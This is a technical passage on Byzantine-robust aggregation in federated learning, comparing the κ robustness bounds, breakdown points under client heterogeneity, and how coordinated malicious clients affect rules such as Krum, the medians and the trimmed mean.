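Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, introduced $\kappa$, which most later theory uses. In full, an aggregation rule $F$ is $(f,\kappa)$-robust if, for any $n$ updates and any set $S$ of $n-f$ of them,

$$\big\lVert F(u_1,\dots,u_n)-\bar u_S\big\rVert^2 \;\le\; \frac{\kappa}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}\lVert u_i-\bar u_S\rVert^2 ,$$

where $\bar u_S$ is the average of the updates in $S$. The condition covers every possible $S$ because the server doesn't know which clients are honest. In particular it covers the honest ones. Whatever the $f$ malicious clients send, the aggregate stays within $\sqrt\kappa$ standard deviations of the honest average, where the standard deviation is the root-mean-square distance of honest updates from their average.

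One strength of this guarantee is that it holds for every choice of updates, without probabilistic assumptions, so it no longer needs the 2017 requirement of similar data and low noise. Differences between clients instead weaken the guarantee by increasing the variance on the right-hand side.

However, the guarantee only bounds a distance and does not identify attackers. Krum can satisfy it while returning a malicious update, as long as that update is close enough to the honest ones. The guarantee also does not rule out a backdoor, which needs only a narrow change to the model. Attackers can use the permitted error again in every round. Guaranteeing individual predictions requires a different approach, such as voting among separately trained models.

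The permitted error can also be large. At $\kappa = 14$, the aggregate can lie up to 3.7 standard deviations from the honest average. If the honest average is shorter than that, the bound doesn't ensure that the aggregate points in roughly the right direction.

The guarantee depends on model size through the variance, which is summed over all parameters. If a million parameters each have variance 1, the standard deviation of an update is 1,000. For a coordinate-wise rule, the value of $\kappa$ doesn't reflect this dependence. A value that holds for single numbers also holds for whole vectors, because squared distances are summed in the same way.

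Other measures make the dependence on the dimension $d$ explicit. *Byzantine-Robust Optimization under (L_0, L_1)-Smoothness* (2026) uses a definition based on distances instead of squared distances, and its bound grows with $\sqrt d$ for the coordinate-wise median but not for the geometric median. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) measures noise by its variance in the noisiest direction. By that standard, both medians and the trimmed mean can be worse than the best possible rule by a factor of about $\sqrt d$, which is 446 for the smallest image network of McMahan and colleagues.

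Zhu and colleagues propose rules that avoid this factor by filtering out updates along the directions in which they vary most. In their basic form, these rules require computation that grows at least as $d^3$, which is about $8\times10^{15}$ for the same small network. They note that faster solvers could bring the computation close to that of a median.

### Reading the published values

The table gives the upper bounds on $\kappa$ from *Fixing by Mixing* for a round of eleven clients. The last row is the lower limit from the previous section, for a server that estimates $f$ correctly.

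| Rule | Bound on $\kappa$ | $f=1$ | $f=4$ | $f=5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum (variant) | $6\left(1+\frac{f}{n-2f}\right)$ | 6.7 | 14 | 36 |
| Coordinate-wise or geometric median | $4\left(1+\frac{f}{n-2f}\right)^2$ | 4.9 | 22 | 144 |
| Trimmed mean | $\frac{6f}{n-2f}\left(1+\frac{f}{n-2f}\right)$ | 0.74 | 19 | 180 |
| Any rule, at least | $\frac{f}{n-2f}$ | 0.11 | 1.3 | 5 |

The table uses a slight variant of Krum that sums the distances to $n-f-1$ other updates instead of $n-f-2$. Its proof covers every $f<n/2$, while the original condition, $2f+2<n$, excludes five malicious clients among eleven. An assessor who finds the value 36 in a report should check which version the system runs.

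The bounds for Krum and the medians do not approach zero when attackers are rare. Krum's bound is 6 even with $f=0$, because Krum returns one client's update instead of the average of all of them. The trimmed mean's bound falls to zero as $f$ does. *Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy* (2026) relies on this property and repeats the proof that the trimmed mean is optimal up to a constant factor.

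At $f=5$, the highest possible $f$, the median and the trimmed mean are the same rule, so the median's smaller bound in the table (144 versus 180) does not make it safer. Their true $\kappa$ is much smaller than either bound. At least one of the six honest values is at or above the median and at least one is at or below it, so the median is no farther from the honest average than the farthest honest value is. Among six numbers, no squared distance from the average can exceed five times the variance. $\kappa$ is therefore at most 5, which is also the lowest value any rule can reach.

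The same argument gives $\kappa \le n-f-1$ for the median and the trimmed mean in general. With four attackers among eleven, this bound is 6, while the published bounds are 22 for the median and 19 for the trimmed mean. A reader who relied on the published bounds would have preferred Krum, whose bound is 14. The argument doesn't help in large rounds. For $n=100$ and $f=10$ it gives 89, while the published bound for the trimmed mean is 0.84. An assessor should therefore use the smaller of the two bounds.

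Bareilles and colleagues address this problem by defining the robustness coefficient $\kappa^\star$ as the smallest $\kappa$ that works for a given rule. A rule that is robust with $\kappa=14$ is also robust with $\kappa=100$, so a published $\kappa$ by itself shows only that $\kappa^\star$ is no larger. To pin $\kappa^\star$ down, one also needs a lower bound, which comes from constructing updates on which the rule does badly. For 100 clients, ten of them malicious, their formulas give:

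| Rule | $\kappa^\star$ is at least | $\kappa^\star$ is at most |
|---|---|---|
| Krum | 1.2 | 6.6 |
| Multi-Krum, averaging 90 updates | 0.5 | 2.6 |

Multi-Krum has the better range, but the ranges overlap, so it has not yet been proven the more robust of the two. Its upper bound is loose when attackers are rare. With no attackers, this version averages every update and makes no error, yet the bound is still 1. Averaging only a handful of updates also brings no provable benefit. In this example, the upper bound falls below Krum's only once the server averages at least 39 of the 100 updates. Bareilles and colleagues leave $\kappa^\star$ for the medians and the trimmed mean as an open problem, although the argument above settles the special case $n=2f+1$ for the coordinate-wise median.

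### Mixing each update with its neighbours

In nearest-neighbour mixing, the server replaces each update with the average of the $n-f$ updates closest to it, including the update itself, before applying a robust rule. In the five-client example, each honest update becomes 1.05, the average of the four honest updates. The malicious 100 becomes about 25.8, the average of 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 100. Krum, the median and the trimmed mean then all return 1.05, the exact honest average. Without mixing, Krum returned 1.0 and the median returned 1.1.

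A malicious update of 1.3 would have been close enough to enter some of the averages, but from there it could not have moved them far. Mixing works because it makes honest updates much more alike while shifting their average only a little. If a rule is $(f,\kappa)$-robust, Allouah and colleagues proved that the same rule after mixing has a coefficient of at most

$$\frac{8f}{n-f}\,(\kappa+1).$$

This bound is proportional to $f/n$, the best possible order, as long as the malicious share stays well below one half. With 100 clients, one of them malicious, Krum's bound falls from 6.1 to 0.57. Because of the constant 8, however, the new bound for Krum is smaller than the old one only if fewer than about 10% of clients are malicious. The added computation is about the same as Krum's own, since the server again compares every pair of updates.

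In practice, mixing can help even when well over 10% of clients are malicious. In 2023, Allouah and colleagues trained a classifier of handwritten digits with seventeen clients, four of them malicious, whose data differed greatly. They tested five attacks and recorded the best accuracy reached during each training run, which slightly overstates how well every method performs. Krum's worst accuracy across the attacks rose from 10%, the same as random guessing, to 70% with mixing. The worst accuracy rose from 19% to 75% for the coordinate-wise median, from 27% to 79% for the trimmed mean, and from 58% to 75% for the geometric median. Ordinary averaging reached 98% without an attack.

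For Krum at these values of $n$ and $f$, mixing weakens the guarantee by raising the theoretical bound from 8.7 to 24, yet accuracy improved by sixty points. This is a good reason not to predict accuracy from $\kappa$. Against one attack, however, mixing lowered the geometric median's accuracy from 92% to 81%.

The same experiments also tested bucketing, an older method that averages random groups of updates before applying the rule. Its worst results were between 36% and 43%. Bucketing makes honest updates more alike only on average across random groupings, so an unlucky grouping can still fail. In further tests from 2024, ARC improved on mixing followed by the trimmed mean, most clearly when client data differed strongly.

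### Guarantees about where the aggregate lies

A validity condition requires the aggregate to lie in a region determined only by the honest updates. The strictest common one is convex validity, which requires the aggregate to be a weighted average of honest updates. The coordinate-wise median can violate it even without attackers, as it did with the three clients who each changed a different parameter. Cambus, Milentijević and colleagues (2026) explain in *Practical Validity Conditions for Byzantine-Tolerant Federated Learning* that practical systems cannot meet convex validity because it is possible only if $f<n/(d+1)$. A model with 199,210 parameters would therefore need more than 199,211 clients to tolerate a single attacker.

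They propose using the smallest ball that contains every honest update. Requiring the aggregate to lie inside this ball is still too strict for large models, but an honest majority is enough if the server accepts any point within $c$ times the ball's radius from its centre. Their best rule achieves a $c$ below $\sqrt2$, but it requires examining every group of $n-f$ clients. There are 330 such groups when $n=11$ and $f=4$, and about 120 billion when $n=50$ and $f=12$.

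Cambus and colleagues also worked out $c$ for existing rules:

| Rule | Proven $c$ | $n=11$, $f=1$ | $n=11$, $f=4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum-diameter averaging (the mean of the $n-f$ updates that lie closest together) | $1+\frac{2f}{n-f}$ | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| Geometric median | $\frac{2(n-f)}{n-2f}$ | 2.2 | 4.7 |
| Medoid (the client's update with the smallest total distance to the rest) | $\frac{3n-2f}{n-2f}$ | 3.4 | 8.3 |

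The honest average also lies inside the ball, so any such rule stays within $(c+1)$ radii of it. This guarantee is weaker than a bound on $\kappa$ because the radius depends on the most unusual honest client. One hospital with rare patients can enlarge the ball even if all the others agree. An earlier criterion, which Farhadkhani and colleagues proposed in 2022, has the same weakness because it compares the error with the largest distance between any two honest updates. The definition of $\kappa$ uses the variance instead, which averages over all honest clients, so that hospital's deviation is only one term in the average.

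A bound on $\kappa$ also implies a validity guarantee. Because the honest standard deviation never exceeds the radius, every $(f,\kappa)$-robust rule satisfies the ball condition with $c=1+\sqrt\kappa$. Validity conditions are most useful when a rule's $\kappa$ is unknown, or when a single aggregate far from all honest updates would do harm by itself.

### From one round to a trained model

So far the guarantees concern a single round. To extend them to a whole training run, suppose that each honest client sends the gradient of the loss on all its data, and that the variance of these gradients is never more than $G^2$. Let $g_t$ be the honest average in round $t$ and $R_t$ the aggregate. By the definition of $\kappa$,

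$$\lVert R_t-g_t\rVert^2\le\kappa G^2 .$$

Suppose also that the honest clients' average loss $\ell$ is smooth, meaning that its gradient changes by at most $L$ times the distance the model moves. If the server moves the model by $-R_t/L$, then

$$\ell(w_{t+1})\;\le\;\ell(w_t)-\frac{1}{2L}\Big(\lVert g_t\rVert^2-\lVert R_t-g_t\rVert^2\Big).$$

The loss therefore falls in every round in which the honest gradient is longer than the error. Attackers can stop progress only after the squared gradient has fallen to about $\kappa G^2$. Adding up the inequality over $T$ rounds gives

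$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert g_t\rVert^2\;\le\;\kappa G^2+\frac{2L\,(\ell_{\text{start}}-\ell_{\min})}{T}.$$

Running more rounds shrinks the last term but not $\kappa G^2$. The server cannot observe $g_t$, so it cannot identify its best model. If it keeps the model from the round whose aggregate has the smallest norm, the theorem in *Fixing by Mixing* bounds the squared gradient norm by $4\kappa G^2$ plus a term that shrinks as $1/T$.

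An assessor should ask about $\kappa G^2$ rather than $\kappa$ alone, because a small $\kappa$ helps little if clients' data are very different, while any finite $\kappa$ is enough if their data are identical, since then $G=0$. If the differences between clients' gradients grow with the size of the gradients, the malicious share that any method can tolerate also falls below one half. Few reports state $G$, but a test with only honest clients could estimate it by measuring the variance of their gradients during training.

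Even a complete guarantee of this kind means only that the honest clients' loss is nearly flat at the final model. It gives no accuracy figure, and a model at a nearly flat point can still be poor. The guarantee also covers only the honest clients' data, which contain no backdoor triggers, so a model that satisfies it can still respond to a trigger.

Most real clients compute gradients on small random samples of their data, which adds noise to every update and gives attackers more room. Farhadkhani and colleagues reduce the noise with momentum, in which each client sends a running average of its gradients,

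$$m_t=\beta\,m_{t-1}+(1-\beta)\,g_t^{\text{client}},$$

with $\beta$ between 0 and 1. As training goes on, the honest running averages move closer together, and the same $\kappa$ then permits a smaller error. In their 2022 experiments, a robust rule without momentum did poorly against some attacks, and so did momentum without a robust rule.

Momentum works better for hospitals that take part in every round than for phones that the server samples once a month, because a phone's running average would be out of date. The theorem also requires the limit on $f$ to hold in every round, so the number of clients the server samples still matters.

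### Comparing the rules

For a small group of organisations, the coordinate-wise median is a sensible starting point. It takes little computation and needs no estimate of $f$, and in small rounds the simple bound $n-f-1$ is often better than the published ones. In large rounds with few attackers, the trimmed mean has the best proven bound if the server does not underestimate $f$. Mixing is worth the extra computation when clients' data differ and the server can handle comparing every pair of updates. Krum alone is hard to recommend now that Multi-Krum has a proof and does better in tests. Clipping works best when added to another rule, with a limit that adapts to the updates.

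The last column of the table below gives the best proven upper bound on $\kappa$ when 10 of 100 clients are malicious. No rule can achieve a $\kappa$ below 0.125 in this setting. Only the bound for the original Krum assumes that honest clients have similar data.

| Rule | Condition on $f$ | What the server must supply | Computing cost grows as | Bound on $\kappa$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum, original | $2f+2<n$, with similar data and low noise | $f$ | $n^2(d+\log n)$ | a different guarantee |
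| Krum, variant | $f<n/2$ | $f$ | $n^2(d+\log n)$ | 6.6 |
| Multi-Krum, averaging $n-f$ updates | $f<n/2$ | $f$ | $n^2(d+\log n)$ | 2.6 |
| Coordinate-wise median | $f<n/2$ | nothing | $nd$ | 5.1 |
| Trimmed mean | $f<n/2$ | $f$ | $nd\log n$ | 0.84 |
| Geometric median | $f<n/2$ | a precision $\epsilon$ | $nd+d/\epsilon^2$ | 5.1 |
| Clipping at a fixed length, then the mean | none | a maximum length | $nd$ | none |
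| ARC, then a robust rule | $f<n/2$ | $f$ | $nd+n\log n$, plus the rule | the rule's own plus 0.25 |
| Nearest-neighbour mixing, then the trimmed mean | $f<n/2$ | $f$ | $n^2d$ | 1.6 |

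## Why the limit is one half, and lower when clients' data differ

Nearly every guarantee in the previous section requires $f<n/2$. No aggregation rule can remove this requirement, because when half the clients are malicious, the malicious and honest clients can swap roles without changing anything the server receives.

Suppose ten clients each report a number, with five reporting 0 and five reporting 10. The correct answer is 0 if the first five are honest and 10 if the other five are. The server receives the same ten numbers in both cases, so a deterministic rule must return the same answer in both, and that answer is wrong by at least 5 in one of them. A random rule is still wrong by at least 5 with probability one half or more in one of the two cases. If the second group reports a million instead of 10, the minimum error in these results grows from 5 to half a million.

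Liu, Gupta and Vaidya (2021) proved in *Approximate Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Distributed Optimization* that when $f\ge n/2$, no deterministic training algorithm can guarantee a model within any fixed distance of the best one for the honest clients.

### Exchanging roles below one half

A malicious minority can imitate part of the honest group, though not all of it. Suppose two of ten clients are malicious, and six clients report 0, two report 10 and two report −10. The honest mean is 2.5 if the pair reporting −10 is malicious, and −2.5 if the pair reporting 10 is. The reports are the same in both cases, so any answer is wrong by at least 2.5 in one of them, a squared error of at least 6.25. The honest variance is 18.75 in both cases, and the ratio of 6.25 to 18.75 is one third, which equals the earlier lower limit on $\kappa$, $f/(n-2f)$.

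The six clients in the middle are honest in both cases and keep the two candidate answers close together. In general there are $n-2f$ such clients, so none are left when half of all clients are attackers.

Liu and colleagues applied the same argument to whole loss functions. They compared the best model for any $n-f$ clients that could be the honest ones with the best model for any $n-2f$ of those clients. If the two models can be more than $\varepsilon$ apart, no deterministic algorithm can guarantee a model within $\varepsilon$ of the honest optimum. If they never are, an algorithm can guarantee a model within $2\varepsilon$, though the one in the proof is too slow for practical use. The impossibility holds even when the server sees every client's entire loss function, so it does not come from the privacy of federated learning.

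### Two constants for heterogeneity

The training guarantee in the previous section assumes that the variance of honest gradients never exceeds $G^2$. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues point out in *Robust Distributed Learning* (2023) that this assumption fails even for least-squares regression. In their example, the model has one parameter $w$, and the two honest clients have gradients $w$ and 0. The variance is $w^2/4$, which has no upper limit.

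They use a weaker condition called $(G,B)$-gradient dissimilarity. Let $g_i(w)$ be the gradient of honest client $i$ at model $w$, and $\bar g(w)$ the honest average. The condition requires, for every $w$,

$$\frac{1}{n-f}\sum_{i\ \text{honest}}\lVert g_i(w)-\bar g(w)\rVert^2\;\le\;G^2+B^2\,\lVert\bar g(w)\rVert^2 .$$

The average gradient $\bar g$ is zero at the best model for the honest clients, so $G^2$ limits how much their gradients differ there. $B^2$ limits how fast these differences grow as $\bar g$ gets longer. The two clients in the example satisfy the condition with $G=0$ and $B^2=1$.

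### A lower breakdown point

Allouah and colleagues proved that an algorithm can guarantee a final loss within $\varepsilon$ of the honest minimum only if

$$\frac fn<\frac{1}{2+B^2}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \varepsilon\;\ge\;\frac{1}{8\mu}\cdot\frac{f}{n-(2+B^2)f}\;G^2 ,$$

where $\mu$ is the smallest curvature of the honest clients' average loss. The breakdown point is therefore one half only when $B=0$. For losses with many local minima, such as those of neural networks, a similar bound applies to the squared gradient at the final model, with $1/4$ in place of $1/(8\mu)$.

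With 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, the factor multiplying $G^2$ is $20/60$, or one third, when $B^2=0$. When $B^2=2$ it is $20/20=1$, and the breakdown point falls to one quarter. The factor rises steeply near the limit:

| $B^2$ | Breakdown point | Factor at $f=10$ | Factor at $f=20$ | Factor at $f=24$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.13 | 0.33 | 0.46 |
| 1 | 33% | 0.14 | 0.50 | 0.86 |
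| 2 | 25% | 0.17 | 1 | 6 |
| 3 | 20% | 0.20 | no guarantee | no guarantee |

This is a worst-case result. For given $G$ and $B$, there are loss functions on which every algorithm fails beyond the limit. A particular system with $B^2=2$ may still train well with 30% malicious clients, but $G$ and $B$ alone do not guarantee it.

The guarantee for a specific rule can end much earlier. Under the new condition, the squared error of the aggregate in one round is at most $\kappa G^2+\kappa B^2\lVert\bar g\rVert^2$. As before, the loss is sure to fall only while this error is smaller than $\lVert\bar g\rVert^2$, which is possible only if $\kappa B^2<1$. The average squared gradient then settles at no more than

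$$\frac{\kappa G^2}{1-\kappa B^2}.$$

With the lowest possible $\kappa$, this equals $fG^2/(n-(2+B^2)f)$, so the lower bound is tight to within a factor of four. Most rules have a larger proven $\kappa$. When 10 of 100 clients are malicious, a guarantee is possible for any $B^2$ below 8, but the published bound for the trimmed mean covers only $B^2$ up to about 1.2, and those for the two medians only up to 0.2. *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx, 2026) proposes a rule related to centered clipping with $\kappa=2f/(n-3f)$, which would cover $B^2$ up to 3.5 here.

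Training can fail when the condition $\kappa B^2<1$ does not hold. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD* (2026) constructs a rule that satisfies the definition of $\kappa$ but makes gradient descent minimise the wrong function. To see how this can happen, suppose that half the honest clients have gradient $1.5w+1$ and the other half $0.5w-1$. The average is $w$, so the best model is $w=0$, and the standard deviation is $0.5w+1$ for positive $w$. With $\kappa=1$, the aggregate can be $0.5w-1$, which stops training at $w=2$. With $\kappa=4$, the aggregate can be $-2$ at every positive $w$, and the model then keeps moving away from zero. For these clients, $B^2$ must be just over 0.25, so $\kappa B^2$ is above 1 when $\kappa=4$.

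### Two scenarios the server cannot tell apart

The formula $1/(2+B^2)$ comes from the smallest number of honest clients that can supply the whole gradient. Suppose that $f$ of the $n-f$ honest clients have the same large gradient and the other $n-2f$ have gradients near zero. The honest variance is then $(n-2f)/f$ times the squared length of the average. The condition allows this when $B^2\ge(n-2f)/f$, or equivalently $f/n\ge1/(2+B^2)$. At that point $f$ honest clients can determine the best model almost alone, and $f$ malicious clients are enough to oppose them.

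Allouah and colleagues build their proof from three groups of clients. With $n=100$, $f=25$, $B^2=2$ and a single parameter, the groups could be:

- 25 clients with loss $\tfrac12(w-z)^2$, which is lowest at $w=z$.
- 50 clients with loss $\tfrac s2w^2$ for a very small $s$, which is lowest at 0 but almost flat.
- 25 clients with loss $\tfrac12w^2$, which is lowest at 0 and steep.

In the first scenario the last 25 clients are malicious, and in the second the first 25 are. The server receives the same gradients in both. With $z=10$ and $s=0.01$, the best model for the honest clients is 9.8 in the first scenario and 0 in the second, so any model the server returns is at least 4.9 away from the best one in at least one scenario.

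Now let $z=100$ and $s=0.0001$. The best models are about 100 and 0, and the unavoidable distance grows to about 50. Yet the honest clients satisfy the condition with $G^2=1/3$ and $B^2=2$ in both scenarios and for both choices of $z$ and $s$. Decreasing $s$ and increasing $z$ further can make the error arbitrarily large without changing $G$ or $B$. When the malicious share is below the breakdown point, the condition sets a minimum $s$, which keeps the error finite and leads to the lower bound on $\varepsilon$.

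In each scenario, all the malicious clients use the same loss function and send its correct gradients in every round. They have a shared objective and pass for honest clients with unusual data. Inspecting their updates cannot expose them, because in the other scenario the same updates come from honest clients. (If the 25 pulled towards different models, they would no longer match the other group, a case for a later section.)

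Gaucher and colleagues found that, in this setting, the server can achieve the best possible error, up to a constant factor, without keeping a record of what each client sent in earlier rounds. This holds when clients send exact gradients and the malicious share is far enough below the limit. When gradients are noisy, the server needs to track clients over time to reach the best error.

### Breakdown in experiments

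In 2023, Allouah and colleagues tested the limit on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Each of ten honest clients held images of only one digit, and between one and nine malicious clients sent reversed updates. The server trained a logistic regression model for 500 rounds, using nearest-neighbour mixing followed by Krum, the trimmed mean or one of the two medians.

All four combinations broke down when around a quarter of clients were malicious, far below one half. Allouah and colleagues report consistent failure above one quarter, and write in their appendix that it begins before that point. They used ten honest clients, so the closest they could get to one quarter was with three malicious clients (23%) or four (29%).

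A breakdown point of one quarter would correspond to $B^2=2$, but the experiment did not measure $B$ independently. It also used only one attack and always applied mixing first, so another rule might have tolerated a larger fraction of attackers. The theorem explains why a breakdown point below one half is possible, but it does not predict this figure.

In another of their experiments, least-squares regression trained successfully under four attacks even though the clients' data differed greatly. Seven honest clients held one data point each, and three more clients were malicious. In a larger version with twenty honest clients, the proven error bound followed the shape of the measured error. When more than a quarter of the clients were malicious, however, the bound was larger than the loss at the start of training, so it was uninformative.

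In more recent tests, Gaucher and colleagues varied both the share of malicious clients and how unevenly the digits were spread across clients. Training failed at a smaller malicious share when the data were more uneven. Accelerated methods, which need fewer rounds of communication, tolerated fewer malicious clients than ordinary gradient descent.

### What makes $B$ large

In the proof, some honest clients have steep losses and others have almost flat ones. Such differences in curvature make $B$ large. If clients' losses have the same curvature but different minima, their gradients differ by the same amount at every model, which raises $G$ and leaves $B$ at zero.

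For convex losses, Allouah and colleagues proved that the condition always holds with

$$B^2=\frac{2L_{\max}}{\mu}-1 ,$$

where $L_{\max}$ is the largest curvature of any honest client's loss. If $L_{\max}$ is ten times $\mu$, this gives $B^2=19$ and a breakdown point below 5%. The formula is very cautious, because it never gives less than 1, even for clients with identical data.

Gaucher and colleagues give an alternative based on how much the clients differ. If the curvature of any two honest clients' losses differs by at most $\Delta$ in every direction, the condition holds with $B^2=2\Delta^2/\mu^2$. This gives $B=0$ when the clients have equal curvature, and $B^2=0.5$, with a breakdown point of 40%, when $\Delta=\mu/2$. If all clients draw their data from the same source, $\Delta$ shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of examples each one holds, so $B^2$ shrinks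 in inverse proportion to the number itself.

*On the Gradient Heterogeneity Dynamics of Adversarially Robust Federated Regression* (Toso, Anderson and colleagues, September 2026) follows heterogeneity through training instead of fixing $G$ and $B$ in advance. For regression problems, it splits heterogeneity into three parts. The first comes from real differences between the clients' underlying models, and more data does not reduce it. The second comes from sample noise and shrinks as clients use more samples. The third depends on how far the starting model was from a good one, and its average over the rounds fades as training continues.

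In their linear analysis, the quantity corresponding to $B^2$ falls in proportion to $1/\tau$, apart from logarithmic factors, where $\tau$ is the number of fresh samples each client uses per round. Ten times as many samples would reduce a $B^2$ of 2 to about 0.2 and raise the corresponding breakdown point from 25% to 45%. For any fixed $\kappa$, enough samples therefore make $\kappa B^2$ small, although $f<n/2$ remains necessary. Real differences between clients still cause an error proportional to $\kappa$.

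This is consistent with the 2023 theorem, because Toso and colleagues assume that every client's inputs have the same standardised covariance. In linear regression, the exact losses then all have equal curvature, and any apparent differences come from sampling. That assumption excludes the steep and flat clients in the proof. It would also be hard to justify if each client held a different digit. The analysis also requires new data in every round, whereas most real clients reuse a fixed dataset. Toso and colleagues leave that case for future work, along with clients that skip rounds or train for several steps before reporting.

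### Estimating $G$ and $B$

Computing $G^2$ and $B^2$ exactly would require checking every possible model, so Allouah and colleagues approximate them. They train a model without malicious clients, pick a second model very far from it, and take 101 evenly spaced models on the line between them. At each one they compute the variance of the honest gradients and the squared length of their average. For each of 100 candidate values of $B^2$, they find the smallest $G^2$ that satisfies the condition at all 101 models, and they keep the pair that gives the lowest error bound.

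The estimate is a pair because a larger $B$ allows a smaller $G$. Suppose that an assessor checks three models, at which the squared average gradient is 100, 10 and 0 and the honest variance is 210, 30 and 8. For $n=100$ and $f=20$, the possible pairs include:

| $B^2$ | Smallest $G^2$ | Factor $f/(n-(2+B^2)f)$ | Error bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 210 | 0.33 | 70 |
| 1 | 110 | 0.5 | 55 |
| 2 | 10 | 1 | 10 |
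| 2.5 | 8 | 2 | 16 |

The best choice is $B^2=2$. With 30 malicious clients, $B^2=2$ is no longer allowed, and the best remaining choice is $B^2=0$, with an error bound of 158. The bound is almost sixteen times as large with ten more attackers, even though the measurements are the same.

A claim that a system has $B=0$, and so tolerates any minority of attackers, means little without the matching $G$, because on a finite set of models $B=0$ always fits if $G$ is large enough. In the MNIST experiment, the bound with $B=0$ was far larger than the bound using both constants.

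An assessor can improve on the straight line by measuring gradients at models from a real training run, since those are the models the server will reach. Clients should compute these gradients on all their data, so that the assessor does not mistake sampling noise for heterogeneity. The result still applies only to the models measured, and an attack may steer training to other models.

### Why attackers can distort the estimate

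All these methods need gradients from clients known to be honest. In a live system the server has only the full set of $n$ updates, but it can use them to bound the honest variance. The upper bound is the variance of all $n$ updates multiplied by $n/(n-f)$, and the lower bound is the smallest variance of any subset of $n-f$ updates.

Attackers can make this range too wide to be useful. In the five-client example, where the attacker sent 100, the honest variance is 0.0125 but the upper estimate is 1,958. A server that relied on the upper estimate would greatly overestimate how much its honest clients differ, and might loosen its defences to avoid excluding them.

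Attackers can also hide heterogeneity. Suppose six honest clients send 0 and two send 10, so the honest variance is 18.75. If two malicious clients also send 0, the eight most similar updates are all 0, and the lower estimate is zero. A server relying on this estimate would discard the two unusual honest clients and calculate a breakdown point close to one half. Malicious clients could also behave honestly while the server measures heterogeneity, and attack afterwards.

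Methods that correct for heterogeneity can have the same weakness if they rely on what clients report. *A Weighted Loss Approach to Robust Federated Learning under Data Heterogeneity* (2025) weights each client's loss by class, so that honest gradients become alike with enough data. It also calculates how far malicious clients can shift the training objective. For example, if the weights are a plain average of the clients' contributions and ten classes are equally common, 20 malicious clients among 100 can raise one class's weight from 10% to 28% by putting their entire contributions on that class.

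The safest estimate of how much clients differ comes from a pilot with clients that the operator has other reasons to trust, such as hospitals whose data it has audited. These clients may be more alike than the full population, which would make the estimate too low. An assessor should therefore ask which clients took part and whether they included those with the most unusual data.

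## Testing the rule against attackers who share an objective

In the previous section's impossibility proof, all malicious clients pull the model towards the same point. Attackers with a common goal tend to send similar updates, and similar updates usually do more damage than the same number of unrelated ones. Testing an aggregation rule against attackers that send random or conflicting updates can therefore make the rule look safer than it is.

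### Why a shared objective aligns updates

Clients that minimise the same malicious loss start each round from the same model and compute gradients of the same function, so their updates point in similar directions even if the clients have never communicated. The updates differ only because each client uses its own data.

Suppose that each update is the sum of a common part of length $s$ and an individual part of length $r$, and that the individual parts are unrelated. In a model with many parameters, unrelated vectors are nearly perpendicular, so the cosine similarity of two such updates is about

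$$\frac{s^2}{s^2+r^2}.$$

The similarity is 0.5 if the two parts are equally long and 0.1 if the individual part is three times as long as the common part. The same formula applies to honest clients, whose common part is the gradient of their average loss.

Attackers who share an objective produce strongly aligned updates only if their data are similar too. Lai, Khalil and colleagues (2025), in *A Client-level Assessment of Collaborative Backdoor Poisoning in Non-IID Federated Learning*, measured this on a dataset of handwritten characters. When malicious clients each trained on their own data with a backdoor trigger added, their updates scattered about as widely as honest ones, and the scatter grew as the clients' data became less similar.

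Coordination removes this limit. In Lai and colleagues' attack, one attacker trains a backdoored model in advance, and every compromised client pushes the shared model towards it. The clients' own data no longer affect the direction of their updates, so the updates stay aligned however much those data differ.

### What alignment is worth in an average

Suppose the server clips updates to length 1 and averages them, and 16 of the 100 clients in a round are malicious. If all 16 push in the same direction, they move the model by $16/100 = 0.16$. If they push in perpendicular directions, their sum has length $\sqrt{16}=4$, so they move the model by 0.04. If eight push one way and eight push the opposite way, they cancel out.

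For $f$ malicious updates of length 1 whose average pairwise cosine similarity is $c$, the distance is

$$\frac{\sqrt{f+f(f-1)\,c}}{n}.$$

Even partial alignment substantially increases the attackers' effect. With 16 attackers, the effect is 0.063 at a similarity of 0.1 and 0.117 at a similarity of 0.5. Full alignment multiplies the effect of perpendicular updates by $\sqrt f$, so large groups gain the most from it.

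By the same formula, if the 84 honest updates are perpendicular to one another, together they move the model by only 0.092, less than the 16 aligned attackers do. The honest clients need an average similarity of about 0.025 to match the attackers, and at 0.1 they move the model by 0.28. An honest majority of 84% therefore does not by itself ensure that honest clients determine where the model goes, because their updates must also be slightly similar to one another.

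### How Krum can select the attackers' update

Krum selects the update with the closest neighbours, so attackers can improve their chances by sending identical updates. Suppose seven honest clients send 0.2, 0.5, 0.8, 1.0, 1.2, 1.5 and 1.8, whose mean is 1.0, and four attackers all send 0.3. With $n=11$ and $f=4$, each score is the sum of the squared distances to an update's five nearest neighbours. An attacker's nearest neighbours are the other three attackers, at distance zero, and the honest 0.2 and 0.5, so its score is $0.01+0.04=0.05$. The lowest honest score is 0.13, so Krum returns 0.3.

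The attackers have chosen the output, but the earlier guarantee still holds. With an honest variance of 0.27 and $\kappa=14$, the aggregate may lie up to 1.93 from the honest mean, and the actual error is 0.7. The variant of Krum for which that bound holds also returns 0.3.

This bound is wide enough to allow negative results, which move the model in the wrong direction. If all four attackers send −0.3, the original Krum returns −0.3 because its score of 0.89 is lower than the best honest score of 1.09.

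Now suppose that the attackers want different things and send 0.3, 1.7, −3 and 6. The honest updates 0.8 and 1.2 tie for the lowest score at 0.90, and Krum returns one of them. Other rules also do better against these attackers:

| Rule | All four send 0.3 | They send 0.3, 1.7, −3 and 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 0.75 | 1.09 |
| Krum | 0.3 | 0.8 or 1.2 |
| Multi-Krum, averaging seven updates | 0.39 | 1.0 |
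| Trimmed mean | 0.53 | 1.0 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 0.5 | 1.0 |

Against the four identical updates, the plain mean comes closest to the honest value of 1.0. It gives the attackers only their 4/11 share of the result, whereas the robust rules discard honest values that happen to lie on the far side. (The plain mean is still no defence, since any one of the attackers could send a million.)

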